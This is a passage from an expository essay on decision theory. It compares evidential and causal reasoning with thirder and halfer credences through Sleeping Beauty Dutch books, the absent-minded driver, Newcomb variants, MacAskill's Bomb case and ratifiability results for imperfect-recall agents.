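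The same exercise gives an odd result in the smoking case, where you imagine choosing whether to smoke in one life after another. If the correlation held however you chose, you could abstain a million times in a row and never have the harmful lesion, even if half the population has it. Carlsmith thinks abstaining would then seem less foolish. If the correlation would instead disappear once people experimented freely, it is unlike the link between exact copies.

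Weak correlations are harder to dismiss. Carlsmith considers someone who reads about prison camps in the First World War and hopes that the guards were kind. If her own kindness is slight evidence of theirs, she seems to have a slight reason to be kinder. A functional decision theorist can deny that she and the guards compute the same function, but an evidential reasoner can only say that the evidence is very weak, or that it disappears given everything else she knows.

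Lewis thought that EDT recommends irrationally "managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree, but they don't think Newcomb's problem shows this, since other theories, including functional decision theory, also recommend one-boxing. A better test of EDT is a case in which its followers do badly by their own standards, and uncertainty about location provides one.

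### Crediting each chooser with both acts

An evidential reasoner may also suspect that she is the predictor's simulation. If she is selfish, she can ignore this possibility, and she takes one box for the usual evidential reason.

If she wants the real person to have the money, whichever of the two she is, her evidential gain from taking one box is the $999,000 × R that Neal calculated, where R is the probability that the other instance chooses as she does. To derive it, suppose she gives equal credence to being real and being simulated. If the two instances choose differently, the real person gets $1,001,000 or nothing, depending on which instance took both boxes. The chooser thinks these outcomes equally likely whatever she does, so a mismatch is worth $500,500 on average:

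V(one box) = R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 500,500

V(two boxes) = R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 500,500

Neal explains why the difference is about twice the causal gain of $499,500 when R is close to 1. The causal gain is from one chooser's decision, and there are two choosers. If both take one box rather than two, the real person is better off by $999,000, the sum of the two gains.

EDT credits each chooser with almost the whole $999,000, because each treats the other's act as correlated with her own. The two choosers' evidential gains add up to nearly $2 million, twice what is at stake. In Newcomb's problem, this double credit makes one-boxing look better by a larger margin but doesn't change which choice is better. It can change the choice when the agent doesn't know how many instances of her there are, because the credit is then larger in worlds that contain more of them.

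### Why evidential reasoners should be halfers

Sleeping Beauty is in that position, since she wakes once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Philosophers test her credences with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent would accept one at a time, knowing how the bookie will offer them, but that together guarantee her a loss. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, compares Christopher Hitchcock's Dutch book with a new one. The table omits the few cents that Briggs adds to each bet so that Beauty isn't indifferent.

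| | Heads (one waking) | Tails (two wakings) |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock's Sunday bet | −$15 | +$15 |
| Hitchcock's bet at each waking | +$10 | −$10 twice |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |
| Briggs's Sunday bet | +$15 | −$15 |
| Briggs's bet at each waking | −$20 | +$5 twice |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

A halfer who follows CDT loses money on Hitchcock's bets. When she wakes, she counts only the current bet, which looks fair at even odds, so she accepts it for the extra cents. A halfer who follows EDT expects to choose the same way at both wakings, so she values the bet at ½ × $10 − ½ × $20 = −$5 and refuses it.

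A thirder who follows EDT loses money on Briggs's bets. She values the waking bet at ⅔ × $10 − ⅓ × $20 = 0, so adding a few cents is enough to make her accept. She counts the second waking twice, first by raising her credence in tails to 2/3 and then by doubling what she wins if the coin landed tails. The evidential halfer counts it only once, so she values the bet at −$5 and refuses.

To state this generally, let C(W) be Beauty's credence in world W before she considers how many times she wakes there, N(W) the number of wakings, and X(W) what she gains at each one. She accepts a bet when:

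EDT with halfing: Σ C(W) × N(W) × X(W) > 0

EDT with thirding: Σ C(W) × N(W)² × X(W) > 0

Briggs proves that no Dutch book works against an agent who bets by the first condition, provided that her credences are coherent and she updates them properly. A causal reasoner can reach the same condition by thirding. The second condition can lead an agent to choose the worse option even without a bookie. In an example from *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), Beauty picks Left or Right at each waking. Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 if it landed tails. On Sunday, the expected value of always picking Left is 2.5, and that of always picking Right is 2. When she wakes, an evidential thirder values them at 5/3 and 8/3, so she picks Right.

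Briggs reaches the same pairing by asking how accurate Beauty's beliefs are. Let c be her credence in heads, and let her penalty at each waking be the squared difference between c and the truth (1 for heads, 0 for tails). If every waking counts separately, her expected penalty is ½(1 − c)² + ½ × 2c², which is lowest at c = 1/3. But an evidential reasoner regards a mistake at one waking as conclusive evidence of the same mistake at the other. Briggs argues that she should average the penalties within each world, or she would again count tails twice. Her expected penalty is then ½(1 − c)² + ½c², which is lowest at c = 1/2.

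The rule that Briggs pairs with EDT keeps Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2 even after she learns that it is Monday. Lewis's version of halfing raises it to 2/3 and is open to a different Dutch book. Ackermans (2026), *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, also argues against Lewis's version. People still defend halfing by pairing it with EDT. For example, *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) relies on EDT to escape Hitchcock's bets and argues that CDT is unsuitable for Beauty's problem.

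### Conitzer's coloured rooms

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Suppose instead that she sees a red sheet of paper on one day and a blue one on the other, with a second coin deciding the order. If she sees red, she can rule out only the case in which the first coin landed heads and Monday's paper was blue. Three equally likely cases remain, and the first coin landed heads in one of them, so by the usual halfing rule her credence in heads falls to 1/3. If she also expects to choose the same way whichever colour she sees, she again counts tails twice.

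Some halfers dispute that 1/3, so Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) uses a case where halfers and thirders should agree. Beauty always wakes twice and forgets the first waking. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

On Sunday a bookie sells her a bet that costs $20 and pays $42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a bet that costs $24 and pays $33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. If she accepts every bet, her gains are:

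| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$22 | −$20 | −$20 | +$22 |
| Bets in white and black rooms | −$24 | +$9 twice | +$9 twice | −$24 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

The Sunday bet is worth $1 on average, so she buys it under either theory. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. Three of the four sequences include exactly one white room, and the fourth has none, so halfers and thirders both give each of those three a credence of 1/3. Under CDT, the new bet's expected payout is ⅔ × $33 = $22, less than its price, so she refuses it. Under EDT, accepting in a white room is strong evidence that she also accepts in a black one. The bet is then worth ⅔ × $18 − ⅓ × $24 = $4, so she accepts. She reasons the same way in a black room, so she loses $2 however the coins land.

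Always accepting the second bet loses $3 on average when judged on Sunday. The policy looks better from the white room because she can rule out "black, then grey", the only sequence in which accepting in a black room loses her money. She still counts the gains from accepting in black rooms where the bet wins.

Conitzer thinks an evidential halfer usually makes two mistakes that cancel out. She counts the effects of her choice too many times, and she gives too little credence to worlds in which she wakes more often. In the coloured rooms she still makes the first mistake, because white and black rooms call for the same reasoning, but her credences are right because she can tell the rooms apart.

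### What an evidential reasoner can reply

Beauty could deny that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer compares this to seeing Kim treat someone on her left kindly and refusing to expect the same of Kim towards people on her right. Beauty might even know from a brain scan that room colour plays no part in her decisions. The correlation also doesn't have to be perfect. If her choices in the two rooms match with probability r, accepting is better than refusing by 12r − 8 dollars, so she accepts whenever r is above 2/3.

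Theorists who study games with forgetful players often build this denial into their models. In *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), an evidential player's choice covers exactly the situations she cannot tell apart from her present one. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) pairs EDT with a general form of the halfing that Briggs recommends. But an evidential reasoner who adopts this restriction gives up cooperation between twins in different hats, which was an advantage of her view over the appeal to uncertainty about location.

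She could also blame the loss on Beauty's amnesia. In reply, Conitzer describes two Beauties who forget nothing. One wakes only in white rooms and the other only in black rooms, and they bet from a joint account. The same bets still lose them $2. Conitzer grants that a sure loss is weaker evidence of irrationality in a pair than in one person, but these two want exactly the same thing, unlike the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He suggests that evidential reasoners might limit their reasoning to cases where a choice is evidence about something in the environment, such as a prediction, rather than about other decisions. That could still justify one-boxing, but not cooperation between twins, which Carlsmith finds the most convincing case against CDT.

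*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a forum post that defends evidential thirders against Briggs's bets, denies that a sure loss shows any mistake. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, she should act on what she believes when she wakes, even though she would have wanted to bind herself. The post also calls it odd to choose one's beliefs about a coin to suit one's decision theory, especially since pairing EDT with halfing assumes that an agent cares equally about all her instances. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* likewise denies that a halfer is irrational just because a bookie can exploit her.

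This defence is consistent, but two-boxers say much the same about binding themselves to take one box. An evidential reasoner who uses it can no longer object to CDT on the grounds that its followers wish they had been bound to act differently. Conitzer's Beauty can't complain that the bookie tricked her. She would still lose if he slept and forgot whenever she did and told her his whole strategy on Sunday.

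The remaining option is to judge whole policies by the credences she had on Sunday, while still counting everything that her policy is evidence for. She would refuse the second bet, because always accepting it loses $3 on average. She also wouldn't have to choose between thirding and halfing, since her credences about where she is would no longer affect what she does. *Imperfect-Recall Games* recommends judging from this earlier standpoint for AI agents and teams, partly because it avoids needing beliefs about situations that a player's strategy never reaches. Carlsmith suspects that any attractive form of EDT needs something like this, but he finds it unclear how much of what she knows she should set aside. For example, if she sets aside even the sight of a million dollars in a transparent box, she will leave the $1,000 beside it.

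## When the copies are exact: what causal reasoning plus thirding achieves

An agent who judges whole policies by her earlier beliefs can ignore which instance she is, but a follower of CDT has to consider it because she asks what her present choice will cause. If all her instances are exact copies with the same information, thirding gives her suitable weights for the instances she might be. In the 1990s, economists worked out how well this approach works, using the example of an absent-minded driver.

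### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. The highway has two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area (worth 0 to him) and the second leads home (worth 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (worth 1). The exits look the same, and at each one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

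The driver can't plan to leave at the second exit, because he won't know when he is there. If he must do the same thing at every exit, leaving gets him 0 and driving on gets him 1, so he plans to drive on. When he reaches an exit, he is equally likely to be at either one, given his plan, so leaving now has an expected value of 2. He wants to abandon the plan, although his tastes haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit. But if he reasons this way, he would have left at the first exit. So this must be the first exit, and he should drive on.

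A driver who can randomise does better. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff, judged from the bar, is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Tossing a coin at each exit gives 1.25. The best value of p is 2/3, which gives 4/3.

Suppose he adopts that policy and comes to an exit. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so thirding gives him a credence of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 that this is the first. He then compares his two acts, assuming that he will keep to p = 2/3 at any later exit:

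Leave: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Drive on: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

He is indifferent between leaving and driving on, so he has no reason to depart from the policy, and it is ratifiable. Halfing would give him a credence of 2/3 that this is the first exit. Leaving would then be worth 4/3 and driving on 5/3, so he would abandon the best policy and drive on.

### What he takes as fixed

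In this calculation, the driver assumes that changing his mind now would not change what he does at the other exit. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a driver who thinks he can reset p for this exit and any later one, while still believing that he followed the old plan up to now. If his plan was to drive on with probability 2/3, he would want to switch to 1/3. He would keep his plan only if it was to drive on with probability 4/9.

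One can also treat the choice as evidence about both exits and let the credences vary with p. A commenter on *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a 2009 forum post by Wei Dai, worked this out with thirding and found that the expected payoff at an exit is (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about p = 0.53. The commenter pointed out that maximising this quantity is a mistake, because it counts a trip past both exits twice although the trip pays only once. The same double counting costs evidential thirders money in Sleeping Beauty's bets.

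| How the driver reasons at an exit | Chance of driving on | Payoff expected at the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Changes this choice only, thirding | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Changes this choice only, halfing | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| Treats the choice as evidence about both exits, thirding | 0.528 | 1.275 |
| Resets this choice and later ones, thirding | 0.444 | 1.185 |

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, concluded that there was no paradox, only different considerations at the planning stage and on the road. In their view, a driver at one exit can determine only what he does there, and he can coordinate his choices at the two exits only before he sets out. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, found this view plausible but saw no reason to accept it as the only one. They answered critics who had called control over later choices a "mysterious psychic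 process" by asking what equally mysterious process could convince a driver that his choice now was no evidence of what he would do in identical circumstances later.

That is a good question for someone who wants a neutral theory of the driver, but a follower of CDT can answer it. She can grant that the driver's choice at one exit is evidence about what he does at the other and still say that only the choice's effects matter. Because the driver forgets each decision, his decision at the first exit can affect whether he reaches the second but not how he decides there.

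She does have to remember that the copies share a policy. The economist Itzhak Gilboa replaced the driver with two agents, each equally likely to reach the first exit, who take each other's behaviour as given. Piccione and Rubinstein pointed out that this game has an equilibrium in which one agent always leaves and the other always drives on. If the one who drives on reaches the first exit, they get home, and otherwise they get 0, for an average of 2. That beats 4/3, but a single driver can't achieve it because he has to follow the same policy at both exits.

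### Why the best policy is always ratifiable

The driver's indifference at p = 2/3 is an example of a general result. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that if an agent's instances are exact copies and she can randomise independently at each choice, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable under CDT with thirding. Jessica Taylor derived a version in 2016 for agents without memory, whose choices depend only on what they currently observe. Her version covers Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging when the predictor runs a copy of the agent.

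The proof uses a very small change in the agent's policy. Suppose the driver raises his chance of driving on from p to p + ε. At each exit he reaches, he now has a chance ε of driving on where he would otherwise have left. The chance that this happens at both exits on one trip is of order ε², which is negligible if ε is small enough. So the change in his expected payoff is almost exactly the sum, over the two exits, of the chance that he reaches the exit times the gain from raising p at that exit alone.

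Thirding uses the same weights. The driver's credence that he is at a given exit is the chance that he reaches it, divided by N, the number of exits he expects to reach on a trip. If G is the expected causal gain from driving on rather than leaving, calculated with those credences, then

V(p + ε) − V(p) = ε × N × G + a remainder of order ε²

For the driver, N is 1 + p and G is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). Their product is 4 − 6p, which is the slope of V(p), and the remainder is −3ε².

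If G is positive and p is below 1, a small enough increase in p would raise V, so p is not the best policy. Likewise, if G is negative and p is above 0, a small enough decrease would raise V. At the best policy, then, either G is zero and he is indifferent, or he is already doing the better act every time. In both cases he has no causal reason to depart from the policy. The argument fails for halfing because a halfer's credences are not proportional to the chances of reaching the exits.

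In 2022 Oesterheld and Conitzer used this argument to describe the ratifiable policies exactly. As Cooper and colleagues restate the result, a policy is ratifiable if and only if the slope of the ex ante payoff is zero or negative in the direction of every available act. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* gives the equivalent result that ratifiable policies are the points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. So an agent who considers only this one choice, and weighs her possible locations by thirding, is in effect checking the slope of her ex ante payoff.

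The result depends on the driver being able to randomise. If he cannot, he has no ratifiable policy: when he expects to drive on he prefers to leave, and when he expects to leave he prefers to drive on. The result also depends on the exits being equally confusing. A driver might always recognise the first exit but, at the second, be unsure which one he has reached. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, considers variants that allow this one-way confusion and constructs one in which the best plan is not optimal once the driver is on the road.

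### When causal reasoning is enough

In some problems the guarantee is stronger, and causal reasoning with thirding leads to the best policy whatever the agent expects her other instances to do. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* proves this for "additive" games, where the total payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each choice.

Aumann, Hart and Perry have an example that fits, in *The Forgetful Passenger*. A passenger rides in a car that leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits. At every exit he can pay $30 for a ticket that wins $100 if the car goes past both. At the start, such a ticket would have one chance in four of winning and an expected loss of $5. At the first exit its prospects are no better, but at the second it has an even chance of winning and an expected gain of $20. The passenger can't tell the exits apart. He reaches the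 second on half of his trips, so thirding gives him a credence of 2/3 that he is at the first. A ticket is then worth

2/3 × (−5) + 1/3 × 20 = $3.33

He buys, and he is right to. He expects to reach 1.5 exits on a trip, and 1.5 × $3.33 is $5, the ex ante value of always buying. The two values match here because what one ticket pays doesn't depend on whether he bought another.

The payoff in Newcomb's problem with one perfect simulation is also additive, if both choosers want the real one to have the money. The simulated chooser's act determines whether the million is there, and the real chooser's act determines whether she gets the extra thousand, so the causal gain from one-boxing was $499,500 whatever the other instance did. With three simulations and a majority vote, the payoff is no longer additive, because a simulated vote matters only if the other two are split. Choosers in that case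 who expected each other to take both boxes had no causal reason to one-box.

### Getting stuck at the first exit

The same trap is easier to see on the highway. Suppose the first exit is now worth 1, the second 0, and driving past both 2. The driver should obviously always drive on. His expected payoff is

V(p) = (1 − p) + 2p² = 1 − p + 2p²

and the causal gain from driving on at an exit, with thirding, is

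G = (4p − 1)/(1 + p)

If he expects always to drive on, G is 1.5 and he drives on. But if he expects always to leave, he is certain that he is at the first exit, since he never gets to the second. Driving on just this once would get him 0, because he would leave at the next exit, whereas leaving now gets him 1. So he leaves, which makes the policy ratifiable even though it is worth half as much as the best one.

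A third ratifiable policy, driving on with probability 1/4, is even worse. G is then zero and he is indifferent, but his expected payoff is 0.875, the lowest that any value of p can give. The slope of the expected payoff is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum, so an agent who checks only the slope can't tell them apart.

The same trouble can arise even if an agent never faces the same choice twice. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a decision-maker who makes one choice, forgets it, and then makes a different one. The best plan is R followed by r, but L followed by l is also ratifiable, because changing only one of the two choices is not an improvement. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* has a case in which the player can win 5 only by choosing Left and then Right at two points she can't tell apart. If she always chooses a third option, Centre, she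 gets 0, and changing her choice at only one point does no better. Choosing Left or Right at random each time would give her an expected 5/4. Even a small move towards this policy, choosing Left and Right with probability ε/2 each, would give her an expected 1.25ε². But the proof misses this gain because all of it is in the remainder that the proof discards.

Among exact copies with the same information, evidential reasoning with halfing avoids these particular traps because the agent considers changing her act at all the indistinguishable points at once. A follower of CDT considers only one change at a time, which may not be enough to avoid them.

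### A bomb in the left-hand box

In 2019 William MacAskill published a case called Bomb as an objection to functional decision theory. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right costs $100. Left is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you to death if you take that box. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you and put the bomb there only if she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note saying that she did predict this. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, and you are the last person in the universe, so nobody else's interests are at stake. Functional decision theory recommends taking Left, because people who would take Left almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill thinks this recommendation is plainly wrong.

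If the simulation saw no bomb, you can infer from seeing one that you are real, and a follower of CDT takes Right. Suppose instead that the simulation also sees a bomb and a note, so the two choosers have the same evidence. Suppose also that both care what happens to the real chooser, whose life is worth $10 million, and that a real chooser who found no bomb would take Left for free. The predictor's rare errors occur when it fills the box.

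Judged in advance, a policy of taking Right on seeing a bomb costs almost exactly $100. A policy of taking Left carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of losing $10 million, an expected loss of far less than a cent. Left is therefore the ex ante optimal policy, so by the theorem it is ratifiable. Whether Right is also ratifiable depends on how likely the chooser thinks she is to be real, which depends on what she expects to do.

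If she expects to take Right, the real chooser will almost certainly see a bomb, just as the simulation does. Thirding therefore gives her a credence of about 1/2 that she is real. If she expects to take Left, the real chooser will almost certainly find an empty box, so anyone who sees a bomb is almost certainly the simulation.

| | She expects to take Right | She expects to take Left |
|---|---|---|
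| Credence that she is real | about 1/2 | about 10⁻²⁴ |
| Gain from Left if she is real | −$9,999,900 | −$9,999,900 |
| Gain from Left if she is simulated | about +$100 | about +$10,000,000 |
| Expected gain from Left | about −$4,999,900 | about +$10,000,000 |

Whichever box a chooser expects to take, she has reason to take it. If she expects to take Right, then taking Left would mean accepting an even chance of burning to death to save someone $100, so she takes Right. If she expects to take Left, she concludes that she is the simulation. Taking Right would then cause the predictor to put a real bomb in the real Left box, killing the real chooser, who takes Left. So she takes Left.

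This gives the Left-taker a better defence than functional decision theory offers. She is all but certain that the bomb in front of her is simulated, so she doesn't have to sacrifice herself for the sake of a case she isn't in. But her near-certainty comes entirely from her own policy. A chooser with the same evidence who expects to take Right is also entitled to her 50% credence that the bomb is real.

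The expectation of taking Left would sustain itself even when Left was a terrible policy. Suppose the predictor errs once in a hundred times. Taking Left then costs an average of $100,000, against $99 for taking Right. Yet a chooser who expects to take Left is still about 99% confident that she is the simulation, and thinks that taking Right would probably kill the real chooser. So causal reasoning with thirding supports whichever policy she already expects to follow, whether bold or cautious.

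As in Newcomb's problem, a selfish chooser can ignore the possibility that she is a simulation with nothing to lose, so she takes Right however unlikely she is to be real.

### What picks out the good policy

The driver has an easy answer because he could make a plan in the bar where he started. If he follows that plan, it causes what he does at both exits, so under CDT he should plan to always drive on when the payoffs are 1, 0 and 2. Once he is on the road, by the theorem, he has no causal reason to abandon the best plan. He is better off than CDT's followers usually are in Newcomb's problem, where they wish they could bind themselves in advance. He only has to remember his decision or work it out again.

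The chooser in Bomb may never have had such an opportunity. If the predictor scanned her before she had heard of the problem, she made no plan that could cause both the simulation's choice and her own. When she faces the bomb, she has only an opinion about what she is likely to do.

She could decide by repeatedly adjusting that opinion towards whichever act looks better. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* observes that a mechanical version of this, repeatedly following the slope, is a way to find ratifiable policies. The result depends on the starting point. The driver with payoffs 1, 0 and 2 ends up always driving on if he starts with p above 1/4, and always leaving if he starts below it. In Bomb the dividing line is close to 1/2. A chooser's starting point could depend on her habits or mood, neither of which is a reason to prefer one policy to the other.

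Game theorists often choose among equilibria by imposing stricter tests. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to games with several players and defines four increasingly strict kinds of equilibrium. Every finite game has at least one of each kind. A common test of this sort is whether a policy would remain an equilibrium if players occasionally made mistakes. This doesn't help the driver, because even if he always has a 1% chance of driving on by accident, G is still about −0.95 and he still prefers to leave.

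She might instead compare the ratifiable policies by their current value to her, given her thirder's credences. This brings back the double counting, though it looks like a natural extension of causal reasoning. At an exit, the original driver values his best policy at 8/5, although it was worth 4/3 at the bar. The computer scientists Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noticed that, once on the road, he would therefore refuse 4/3 to give up the trip, a price he had thought fair before he left. In Bomb, the same method counts the tiny risk of death under Left twice, once for the simulation whose choice leads to it and once for the real chooser who suffers it. If she values her life at $10 million, this makes no difference to her choice. But if she valued it at $7 × 10²⁵, avoiding the risk would be worth $70 in advance and about $140 at the moment of choice, so she would wrongly prefer to pay the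 $100.

Choosing the ratifiable policy with the highest ex ante value always works. Since every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable, this means choosing an ex ante optimal policy, and checking that it is ratifiable rules nothing out. In his forum post, Dai asks why Aumann and his colleagues didn't simply have the driver remember or recompute the best plan at each exit and carry it out. He grants that this makes no use of the probability of being at the first exit, which intuitively ought to matter.

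Finding the best policy is much harder than finding a ratifiable one, which is the local problem that causal reasoning solves. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected payoff is NP-hard, even if the agent faces only one kind of choice, and so is deciding whether a ratifiable policy does. By contrast, *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that finding some ratifiable policy to a modest degree of accuracy takes only polynomial time, which computer scientists count as tractable.

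A causalist can hardly call the final comparison causal if there was no earlier moment of planning. To compare always taking Left with always taking Right, the chooser in Bomb has to imagine her act and the simulation's changing together. According to CDT, she can cause only one of those acts. She could say that she is choosing what their common algorithm returns, or that her choice is evidence of what the other chooser does, but CDT was supposed to work without either idea.

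## When the predictor is not a copy: how far the repair extends

So far, causal reasoning has reached the ex ante optimal policy only when there are exact copies of the agent. Most predictors would be cruder. They might simulate the agent sometimes and guess otherwise, or infer her choice from a relative who thinks much as she does. Cooper and colleagues ask whether she can treat the resulting links between choice and prediction as if copies of her had produced them, so that CDT with suitable self-locating beliefs again supports the best policy. They prove that this works for a wide range of links, but that no acceptable beliefs make it work for all of them.

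### A predictor who guesses half the time

One of their examples is a predictor who is right 75% of the time. He tosses a fair coin before he fills the boxes. If it lands tails, he simulates the chooser and puts the million in the opaque box if and only if the simulation takes one box. If it lands heads, he simulates nobody and decides at random whether to put the million in. A one-boxer therefore finds the million 75% of the time, and a two-boxer 25% of the time.

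A chooser who sees the boxes is in Sleeping Beauty's position, because there is one instance of her after heads and two after tails. She could be real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. A thirder gives each possibility a credence of 1/3. A halfer gives 1/2 to heads and splits the rest equally between the two tails possibilities, so her credence that she is simulated is only 1/4.

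With $1,000 in the transparent box, both credences are far above the threshold of 1/1001, and the chooser takes one box either way. Suppose instead that the transparent box holds $400,000. Judged in advance, the two policies are worth:

One box: 0.75 × 1,000,000 = $750,000

Both boxes: 0.25 × 1,000,000 + 400,000 = $650,000

If s is the chooser's credence that she is simulated, her expected causal gain from taking one box is

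s × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 400,000

A thirder expects to gain $66,667 by taking only one box, so she does. A halfer expects to lose $50,000 by doing the same, so she takes both, which is the worse policy. The thirder switches to both boxes only when the visible prize exceeds $500,000, the point at which two-boxing becomes the better policy, while the halfer switches too early, at $333,333.

The same success rate could come from a different procedure. Suppose the predictor always simulates the chooser, but an assistant fills the opaque box wrongly one time in four. Thirders and halfers then both assign a credence of 1/2 to her being simulated. A simulated chooser who takes one box raises the chance of the million from 25% to 75%, which is worth $500,000. The expected gain from taking one box is ½ × 500,000 − ½ × 400,000 = $50,000, so thirders and halfers both do so. The halfer's choice therefore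 depends on how the predictor achieves his accuracy, even though each policy has the same prospects under either procedure.

Cooper and colleagues point out that such a model can also include superfluous simulations without changing which policies are ratifiable. For example, the predictor might run 99 simulations and follow one at random.

| How the predictor works | Average number of instances | Thirder's credence that she is simulated | Expected gain from one box |
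|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates on tails, guesses on heads | 1.5 | 1/3 | $66,667 |
| Simulates once, errs one time in four | 2 | 1/2 | $50,000 |
| Runs 99 simulations, follows one, errs one time in four | 100 | 99/100 | $1,000 |

In every row, the number of instances multiplied by the expected gain is $100,000, which is one-boxing's advantage when evaluated in advance. Extra simulations make it more likely that the chooser is simulated, but make each simulated choice matter less.

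If she knows which procedure the predictor uses, her credence is about real simulations, and she might be any one of them. But if she knows only that he is right 75% of the time, whichever choice people make, every row of the table leads her to the same decision. The decision therefore gives her no reason to prefer 1/3 to 99/100 as the probability that she is simulated. If the predictor runs no simulations, all three figures are wrong about where she might be, though each is still a sound basis for calculating what to do.

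### Dorothea and Theodora

Cooper and colleagues call anything whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy a "dependant". A dependence function F describes how it varies. If p is the probability that the agent takes one box, an exact copy has F(p) = p, and the 75% predictor fills the opaque box with probability F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. The function describes what the agent believes about the dependant given her policy, which doesn't have to involve a causal influence.

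Their main example concerns twins caught robbing a bank. Dorothea can cooperate with her sister Theodora by keeping silent, or defect by testifying against her. Theodora has the same choice, but she takes a drug that stops her forming memories and makes the choice on two separate wakings. If she testifies on either occasion, Dorothea suffers as if she had defected outright. These are Dorothea's payoffs:

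| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea loses 2 by cooperating, whatever Theodora does, and gains 3 if Theodora cooperates both times. If Dorothea is certain that she is simply Dorothea, she should defect according to CDT.

The twins reason alike, though not identically. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each waking with probability

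F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora is the more indecisive of the two. Even if Dorothea is certain to cooperate, Theodora does so only five times in six. She has to cooperate twice, and she randomises independently each time, so her probability enters Dorothea's expected payoff squared:

V(p) = 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)²

Theodora behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea on each waking, then did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. The majority of three cooperates with probability 3p² − 2p³, so Theodora would cooperate with probability 1/6 + (2/3)(3p² − 2p³), which is F(p). She behaves this way even though she is not a copy of Dorothea and may not be simulating her at all.

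Dorothea can therefore reason as though there were seven instances of her, six simulated by Theodora and one real. By thirding, her credence that she is simulated is 6/7. As in the earlier majority vote, a simulated choice matters only if the other two simulations on that waking split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Cooperating then raises Theodora's chance of cooperating from 1/6 to 5/6, and it benefits Dorothea only if Theodora also cooperates on her other waking. The causal gain from cooperating is

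G = 6/7 × 3 × 2p(1 − p) × 2/3 × F(p) − 1/7 × 2

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her expected payoff | Causal gain from cooperating | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | −0.29 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | −0.29 | No |

Dorothea now has a causal defence of cooperating with probability 0.88, which is the best policy. But she has an equally good defence of cooperating with probability 0.36, the worst policy, and of never cooperating. Like the absent-minded driver, she can get stuck on a worse policy. If she keeps adjusting p towards whichever act looks better, she ends up at 0.88 from any starting point above 0.36 and at 0 from any starting point below it.

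It is also odd for Dorothea to believe that she may be in Theodora's head. Theodora cares about her own sentence, but the simulated agents in this model all act for Dorothea's benefit, because the calculation includes only Dorothea's payoff. Dorothea is therefore imagining agents who share her aims and control what Theodora does.

### Which links simulations can reproduce

A rule of this kind takes a fixed number of independent samples of the agent's acts and responds to them. With two acts, the probability of each possible set of samples is a product of p's and (1 − p)'s, so the dependant's behaviour must be a polynomial in p and 1 − p with no negative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues also prove the converse, that simulations can exactly reproduce any dependence function of that form. If the agent thirds over the simulations, every ex ante optimal policy is then ratifiable.

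When there are two acts, nearly all polynomial dependence functions qualify. The exceptions are the non-constant ones that reach 0 or 1 at some value of p strictly between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a dependant cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p). It always defects if the agent always defects, so it must defect whenever all its samples show defection. When p is 1/2, it must be certain to cooperate. But however many samples it takes, they could all show defection, and it would then defect.

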